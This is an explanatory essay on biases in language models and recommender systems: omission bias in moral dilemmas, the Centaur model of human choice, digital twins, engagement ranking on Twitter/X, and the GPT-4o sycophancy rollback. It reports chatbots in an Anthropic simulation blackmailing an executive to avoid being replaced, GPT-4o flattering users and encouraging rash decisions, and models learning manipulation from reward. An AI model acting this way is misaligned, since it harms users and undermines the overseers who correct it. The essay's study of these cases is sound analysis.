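Format seems to matter in other studies too. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, where pulling a lever kills one person but saves several others. The model answered "yes" only 14% of the time to "Should I pull the lever?", but 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. The two questions aren't quite equivalent, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. But GPT-4o also answered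 "yes" every time when Himmelreich kept "should" and described the scenario instead of just naming it. On the original prompt, 69% of its responses were refusals or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes these to safety behaviour triggered by the request for advice. If so, some of the apparent preference for inaction is a habit of declining to advise, which would be consistent with it coming from fine-tuning.

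### Whether newer models still do it

Omission bias has weakened in some larger models but has not disappeared. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who could put it down is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the model is asked whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so it has followed the default rather than a consistent view of whether the deer should be put down.

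Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in 17.9% of the dilemmas, Grok 4.3 in 11.9% and GLM-4.6 in 25.2%. Gemma-3-12B, a small model, had the highest rate at 55%, compared with 29.8% for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model also had the lower rate in the two other families that the team compared. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a test of 45 models, found that larger size can reduce other cognitive biases too.

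These rates probably overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated followers of five moral philosophies disagreed. This raised the average rate across the eight models in the main test to 30%, from about 17% in a random sample. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the newer models are still more biased than people.

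The test also doesn't separate omission bias from the "no" bias, because "no" always means inaction. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%. Huang found that Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to nearly everything when asked whether it approved or opposed, but in *OMIT the Action* it gave two "no" answers to fewer than a fifth of the dilemmas. Its tendency to say "no" must therefore depend heavily on how the question is put.

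Reasoning before answering helps, though it can replace a bias towards inaction with one towards intervention. When Lee and colleagues told the eight models to think step by step, the average share of dilemmas with two "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, but the share with two "yes" answers, which means intervening whatever the outcome, rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Consistent answers increased by only 8 points, to 71.7%. But asking models for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised the omission rate to 40.4%, and asking them to imagine the reversed situation raised it to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that choose inaction early use the remaining steps to justify it.

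Himmelreich also found mixed effects in OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. On the trolley problem, they answered "yes" between 86% and 100% of the time across four wordings. Their answers varied much more on the footbridge dilemma, where saving the group requires pushing someone to their death. The share of "yes" answers from o3-mini ranged from 2% to 71%, partly because it often refused to answer. Even the same wording may not produce stable results. GPT-4o's "yes" rate on the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the listed model version hadn't changed.

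The "no" bias also varies across newer models. In Huang's experiments, extended reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall score by 0.70 points, and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position, but the bias towards the word "no" remained. The reasoning setting also does not reliably show how much a model reasons, since Sonnet 4.6 did no measurable reasoning in 96.5% of its calls on the low setting.

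Some newer models instead tend to endorse whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased when Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose", but with neutral labels it showed this preference at 0.42 on the same scale. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

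The models gave more stable answers when Huang dropped the yes-or-no format and asked them to say in their own words what they would do. They committed to a course of action in 97.5% of these responses, and their choices largely agreed with their separate ratings on numerical scales. People who ask a chatbot an open question may therefore get steadier advice than the yes-or-no tests suggest. But many people will ask "Should I stay?" or "Should I leave?", and a free-text reply to such a question can still begin with "no".

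## Centaur: a model trained to predict human choices

Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 that showed neither omission bias nor the "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' study, is meant to predict what people do in psychology experiments, not to give advice. Most models of human choice cover a single kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted one that would work for any experiment that can be described in words. Like the chess program Maia-3, Centaur has to predict people's mistakes as well as their good choices. A model that did this reliably would be useful to psychologists, and perhaps also to anyone who wants to profit from those mistakes.

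### Ten million choices written out as text

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on learning, memory, decision-making and other topics. The researchers rewrote the experiments by hand as plain text, with one document for each person's session. In one task, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. Each document for this task contains the instructions and then lists, for each tree, how leafy and branchy it was, which garden it was for, which key the participant pressed, how many points that earned, and what the other key would have earned.

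Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these documents. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and trained a small set of extra ones, 0.15% as many. One pass through the data took about five days on a graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting. The model was trained to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions or the next tree.

### Scores on new people and new tasks

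The researchers held back data from 10% of participants for testing. They scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a participant actually made, so lower scores are better. With two options, giving each a 50% probability scores 0.69. The percentages below convert the scores back into probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised model |
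|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Familiar kind of game, now with three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. Another test replaced a cover story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets. Centaur also did well on six kinds of experiment absent from its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. In a separate test using economic games, it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. It therefore seems to have learned something particular to people.

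However, the specialised models were at a disadvantage. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's prompt contained everything the person had done so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to each individual. In the three-option game, the specialised model also had to use settings from a two-option game. The logical reasoning result is also weaker than it looks. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format throughout, giving each answer equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

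### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

People's choices in a long experiment follow habits, such as repeating the last key or alternating between two. A model can use these habits to predict the next key without using information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even with no task in the prompt, but did worse than them on other tasks without the history of choices.

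Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They altered the prompt in three ways:

- With the instructions removed but the record of the session left in place, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to answer "J" every time, it again beat them on all four.
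- With everything removed except the sequence of keys, it beat them on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The false instruction to press J every time seems the weakest evidence for this. Centaur is trained to predict participants' choices, and the record in its prompt showed someone who plainly wasn't following that instruction. A careful human reader would also have predicted a key other than J. Removing the instructions doesn't prove much either, because the record still describes the trees and the points.

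The result with only the sequence of keys is harder to explain away, because Centaur beat the specialised models half the time even though they had the details of the task and it had none. But Centaur did best on all four tasks when it had the full prompt, so it was using some of the task information. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said that the criticism doesn't refute the broader programme but does shift the burden of proof. Live Science also put the criticism to the researchers behind Centaur and had received no response when it published.

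Habits are part of human behaviour, so a model deserves some credit for predicting them. But a good average score can hide a failure to capture the particular bias an experiment was designed to measure. Namazova and colleagues found signs of this when they ran Centaur by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt in place of a person's.

One of their games had two slot machines. The first paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. People notice within several rounds and switch. In some runs, Centaur stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama, which had predicted people's choices less well, switched more like people did. A rule of always repeating the last choice has the same strength and weakness as Centaur here, since it correctly predicts people's choices on nearly every round except the switch, but never switches when it makes the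 choices itself.

On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept using an outdated rule much more often than people do. This could be a kind of bias amplification, in which each repeated choice makes the next more likely. But Centaur also abandoned correct rules too often, so it may just be bad at the test.

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, with better results. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it earned about as much as people (54.12 points against 52.78) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left. The two teams measured different things, but it is still hard to see how both could be right about whether Centaur explores as people do.

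### Predicting a bias and having one

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) describes Centaur as a reader given the start of a story about someone in an experiment and asked to finish it. On this view, Centaur predicts what the participant will do and never takes part in the experiment itself, so it can be correct when it predicts that a participant will fall for a trick. Its answers to the moral dilemmas are likewise better understood as guesses about what a participant would say than as advice.

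Whether Centaur's predictions help or harm people depends on how they are used. If a shopping assistant bought whatever Centaur predicted the customer would buy, it would make the same mistakes the customer would. Another assistant could use the same predictions to notice when a customer was about to make a mistake and warn them.

AI systems that make choices can have biases of their own. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested language models on tasks where they could pay to uncover information before choosing. Defaults and recommendations swayed the models differently from how they sway people. Some models chose without uncovering anything, while others paid far too much for information. Giving the models examples to encourage more human-like behaviour sometimes reduced these extremes, but the models remained sensitive to nudges.

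### Digital twins

Centaur's training data contain no information about the participants beyond what they did in the session. A "digital twin" is meant to model one particular person, usually by giving a language model a lot of information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. Most of the results are for twins running on GPT-4.1.

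Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer one point off scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether the twins gave higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
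| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given the extra answers and twins given only demographic facts was within statistical error. The extra answers helped somewhat more with ranking people, but the correlation was still low, at 0.197. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, also found that many models stayed close to the population average, with GPT-4 as a partial exception.

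The twins were also too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and nearly all of them gave high school as their father's highest level of education. They resemble the program in the surgery example that always gave the more likely answer. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, conservatives supported regulating fees and surcharges less than liberals did, and the twins exaggerated liberals' support.

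The twins often gave more rational answers than people, and they did far better on factual questions. But they did reproduce some famous cognitive biases, even when the people studied did not. In a well-known organ donation scenario, the twins showed a strong default effect, meaning that they tended to keep whichever option was preselected, while the people showed none. In a new scenario about green energy, only the people showed this effect.

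Peng and colleagues found something similar when they tested a published method for reducing the spread of false news, which asks people to judge a headline's accuracy before they decide what to share. When the headlines were entertaining, the method had no detectable effect on 1,003 people, but it worked on their digital twins. This is probably because the original findings were in the model's training data and the twins' responses reproduced them.

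Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for the twins. It was more accurate than Llama 3.1 but less accurate than GPT-4.1, so training on ten million human choices did not make up for a weaker starting model. They suggest it fell short because it had learned to answer one question at a time, while their surveys had many, and because it had not been trained to use a description of a person.

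### From prediction to exploitation

Someone who wants to exploit people's errors with a predictive model has to search it for conditions that produce the choice they want, and those conditions then have to work on real people. Binz and colleagues propose that psychologists run a benign version of this search, using Centaur to find the experimental designs with the largest effects. A company could try the same with prices or sales pages. Centaur is easy to access, since the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* offers it for download and it runs on one large graphics processor.

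The best evidence that such a search can succeed predates Centaur. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used neural networks that model how people choose to train an adversary, a second program meant to steer people towards a chosen pattern of behaviour. It succeeded in all three tasks they tried, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response, and dealing with another player. Dayan later co-authored the Centaur paper.

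*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a later contest in which teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices as strongly as possible. Some teams used quantitative models of this kind, and others used qualitative principles from psychology. According to Loewenstein in *Towards Choice Engineering*, the quantitative approach was the most effective.

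So accurate prediction can help someone steer people, at least in simple games where the designer controls the rewards. These games are very different from selling insurance or winning votes, where the designer controls much less and people can walk away. None of these experiments used Centaur, and its poor play when run on its own would make it worse at planning a long interaction.

A company that relied on digital twins could also draw the wrong conclusions. In the green energy study, it would have concluded that defaults made no difference, when they did. Peng and colleagues also asked 68 academics, managers and students to forecast the results of five of the experiments, including that one. The results from human participants were consistent with the average forecasts in all five. For now, someone planning to manipulate people might get better predictions by asking a few colleagues than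 by using digital twins.

### Barring behavioural science from training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Penn State law professor Skladany (2025) calls on lawmakers to keep behavioural economics and neuroscience research out of training data. Skladany thinks it is nearly impossible for restrictions on a chatbot's output to catch everything harmful. The ban would cover research on framing effects, anchoring, loss aversion, herd behaviour, choice overload and several other biases, as well as research on how regions of the brain interact and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

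Filtering can work for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of several language models. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and kept their unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning it when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of such text. This is an advantage over training a model to refuse, which people can often undo if they have a copy of the model. But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

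That exception matters more for manipulation than for biology. Instructions for making a pathogen are long and technical, whereas a user can explain the framing effect in two sentences and ask for a leaflet that uses it. Knowledge of manipulation is also much harder to isolate, because novels, sales scripts, divorce forums and political speeches are full of people exploiting each other's weaknesses, and few of these texts refer to behavioural economics.

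Skladany's opening example illustrates the difficulty. In a simulation run by Anthropic, chatbots found out from an executive's emails that they were about to be replaced, and often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. A model can come up with blackmail without research on loss aversion, because blackmail appears in many stories.

A system can also learn to manipulate people from rewards. The clinic's leaflet program, for example, could have found the more effective wording with no psychology papers in its training data. Chatbots trained on users' reactions can learn manipulation the same way, and some traits can pass from one model to another through data that a filter would not flag. A ban on research would not cover the records of clicks, purchases and ratings that a company would use to fit a model to its own customers.

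The contest on steering choices supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The qualitative principles, which are closer to what a chatbot would learn from textbooks, were less effective than the quantitative models. But those models also came from behavioural research, so a thorough ban would presumably cover them, as well as Psych-101.

The ban would have drawbacks for the people it is meant to protect. A chatbot with no knowledge of these biases would be less able to warn a patient about the wording of a survival rate, or point out that a shop's "original price" is an anchor. Developers could supply the missing research in the prompt when a user asks for this kind of help, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests this would work, but a manipulator could do the same. The drawbacks seem especially large for the neuroscience part of the ban. How regions of the brain interact is basic to understanding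 strokes and epilepsy, and it is unclear how much a scammer would gain from it.

A narrower version might be easier to defend. Developers could filter out practical guides to pressuring and deceiving people, but keep research that explains why such tactics work. This might make a model less skilled at manipulation when a user simply asks for it. Developers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes the guides, then comparing how well each manipulates consenting volunteers. They would need to repeat the comparison after training both models for sales or approval, since that training could teach the filtered model the same tactics.

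## Engagement ranking on Twitter: learning from clicks

A social media feed also predicts what people will choose, but unlike Centaur it uses the predictions to decide what they see next. Twitter was already ranking posts by predicted engagement in April 2023, before it became X. People may engage with a post because they want more like it, or they may engage by reflex and say, if asked, that they don't want more. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they wanted the posts they were shown.

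### Two timelines for each user

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users who opened Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what Twitter's chronological timeline shows. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both timelines, so the comparison helps separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of accounts.

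Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two timelines mixed together in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) gave the raw averages in a preprint with the same title:

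| Measure | Chronological | Algorithm | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Tweets hostile to the opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Users want such tweets, all topics (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Users want such tweets, political only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

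The standard deviation here measures how much chronological timelines differ between users. Measured this way, the increase in anger is fairly large, but it is only a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. About 3 more in every 100 tweets are hostile. In another audit, people viewed about 30 tweets per session, which would mean roughly one extra hostile tweet each time. The tweets the algorithm chose also made participants feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. GPT-4 also labelled the tweets, with similar results, so the participants' politics probably don't explain the differences in content.

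Users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the chronological timeline overall, but they wanted its political tweets less. When asked whether they wanted a political tweet, they still said yes more often than no in both timelines. Yet Twitter's internal experiments show that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

### Ranking by what users say they want

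Milli and colleagues also simulated an alternative timeline by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those the algorithm chose.

Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. Such a feed would be more pleasant, but it could leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

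The simulation had few civil tweets from the other side to offer because it could choose from only 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. A platform could choose from many more tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and nobody used the alternative feed for an extended period.

### A user who cannot stop scrolling

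*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The paper's model shows how a platform could misread its users in the same way, even if it wanted only to please them.

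In the model, a user has impulsive and considered preferences. Each item is worth v to the considered side, and seeing it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see the next one, regardless of what the considered side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average, this gives:

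- items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the scrolling after that. If the net value would be negative, the considered side foresees this and the user stays away. Suppose that v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
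|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises, visits get longer and the user gets less out of them, until the user abruptly quits. A platform that maximised visit length would set p to 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

Longer visits can also benefit the user. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.8 because the content holds the user's considered interest for longer, the average visit is again five items, but its net value is 10. Someone who sees only that the average visit lasts five items can't tell whether its net value is 1 or 10.

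Removing everything moreish can also leave users worse off. If items with p = 0.5 were also more enjoyable, with v = 4, a visit would be worth 5 to the user, compared with 4 when nothing is moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use satisfaction surveys, among other things, to learn which kind of content they have.

### Biased learning from automatic choices

Quick choices can also reflect prejudices that people would reject on reflection. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested that they belonged to the participant's own group or another one. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, and the bias was stronger among participants randomly assigned to choose in a hurry. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices was also more biased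 against the other group than one trained on the unhurried choices.

They describe the effect with a formula in which bias shrinks the value of a post from another group. Suppose a user values two posts equally, one from their own group and one from another, at 2 on a scale where the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%. If bias shrinks the value of the other group's post by 10% when the user chooses carefully, the chance of a click on it falls to 86%. If bias shrinks it by 40% when the user is rushed, the chance falls to 77%. These percentages are only illustrative, but a record of quick clicks can make it look as if the user prefers their own group's post when they value both equally.

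The algorithm may then widen the gap. It lacks data on some of what makes a post appealing, so it predicts the same click rate for all posts with the same recorded features. If group were the only recorded difference between posts, it would rank every post from the user's own group above every post from the other group, however small the gap in clicks. The classifier that called every array of faces sad amplified bias in the same way.

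Agan and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory by auditing two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from how people scroll through posts, while People You May Know learns from whom they choose as friends, which users described as a less automatic decision. In the US, News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. Own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked nearly as high as other-group posts in the next quarter up. People You May Know showed no detectable bias. The researchers found the same pattern in India between Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the film experiment is better evidence that haste is responsible.

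However, slowing people down won't remove every bias. On Twitter, ranking posts by what people said they wanted made the timeline favour their own political side more, so people may keep this preference even on reflection.

Deliberate engagement can also be a poor guide to what users value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 US users with the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own, but the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

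Replies may be part of the reason. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Writing a reply takes more thought than liking a post, so haste can't be the whole explanation. When a user replies to object to a post, the ranking counts the reply as interest. Epstein and colleagues didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

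### The same choices, different goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to separate a user's impulses from what the person really wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce that same behaviour.

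Suppose that a user always opens an angry political post when the alternative is a friend's holiday photo. At least four explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| Angry posts | Picks what they want most |
| Photos | Gives in to whatever is most provocative |
| Photos | Picks what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Opens angry posts out of habit |

The first user is rational with a slightly odd goal, and the second has an ordinary goal and a bias. More data about what the user does won't show which description is correct. If the user ignores angry posts on Sunday mornings, the first description can be adjusted to say that the user wants angry posts except on Sunday mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

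Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that does only that. The first explanation is just that the user wants to do whatever they do, so it adds almost nothing to this minimum, and neither does the fourth. The second also has to specify what provokes this user and how strongly, so a preference for simplicity would probably count against it.

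The third explanation reverses both parts of the first, so the user has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. Reversing any explanation this way adds only a few characters, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish a person's goals from their opposite. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones, and they support this by pointing out how much detail it takes to describe a bias such as anchoring.

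An assumption about people that doesn't come from the data can settle which of their responses reflect what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that considered preferences are the real ones. Agan and colleagues assume that slow choices are closer to what people want than fast ones, and the alternative Twitter ranking relies on users' survey answers. These assumptions are sensible but could be wrong in a particular case. For example, a user might say no to angry posts in a survey just to make a good impression. The same difficulty applies to a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer, or to audience reactions used to train a language model.

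Information about how a person reached a decision can also help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his confidence means he will win. Someone who saw her calculation could tell which, but only if they already knew what its parts meant.

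The problem also affects what counts as manipulation. If a misleading advert persuades people to buy a product, a system that treats every purchase as evidence of what people want will infer that they like it. Calling the advert manipulative requires assuming that it changed the buyers' behaviour but not their goals.

### Whether feeds change people's attitudes

A feed can show people angrier posts without changing what they think, and several large experiments suggest this usually happens. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) substantially reduced how much users saw from like-minded sources, which also reduced uncivil content. They did not find that like-minded sources polarised people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a 2025 study of YouTube, randomly assigned people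 to different recommendation systems and surveyed them after five videos. The systems changed what people watched and for how long, but barely changed their political attitudes. The study doesn't rule out effects from longer exposure or on especially susceptible people.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect than earlier studies by testing what happens when an algorithm is switched on as well as off. Most earlier studies had changed or switched off an algorithm that people were already using. In the summer of 2023, the study randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to have Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points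 more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, and neither switch significantly changed people's party loyalties or their feelings about the two parties.

The accounts that people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and people kept following such accounts after switching it off. If so, an experiment that only removes the algorithm could miss much of its influence, and the chronological timelines in the Twitter audit already reflected some of the algorithm's past recommendations. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have been easier to influence than other users. Adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics didn't change the result.

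Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down X's feed changed how people felt about the opposing party. Feeds can therefore affect these feelings, even though turning X's own algorithm on or off did not.

It is less clear how much of the conservative shift came from learning from clicks. In the February 2023 audit, the algorithm promoted Elon Musk's tweets far more than anyone else's. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, Twitter's feed reflected its owner's decisions as well as its users' behaviour.

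## GPT-4o: training on users' approval

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can change what it writes, whereas Twitter's algorithm could only rank posts that people had already written. OpenAI used this kind of training in an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

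### The April 2025 update

The update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of two public explanations, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data and better use of memory and feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

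Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores half a point lower than a frank one on the main signal, but a full point higher on the thumbs signal. Training favours the frank answer until the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the main one. It then favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI's shorter explanation from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that OpenAI already used thumbs data to shape its models, whereas the later account presents the thumbs reward as new. In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was surprised OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. Both of OpenAI's accounts could be right if it had previously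 used the data in some other way. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the problem that reward caused.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests. The model did well on fixed sets of questions, including questions about its behaviour, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch thought this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Willison considered that decision the biggest mistake.

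The A/B test was also partly circular, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used to train the update. Better ratings in such a test can confirm that the training worked, but not that the ratings were a good signal to train on.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase with volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more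 weight and to offer a choice of default personalities. That choice may not help much with sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery could choose the most flattering personality.

### How a slight preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences makes an AI model more sycophantic. They started with the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning raters' preferences into rewards. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

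Next, the language model trains against these rewards, with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model before this stage of training. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

new probability = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the base model. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

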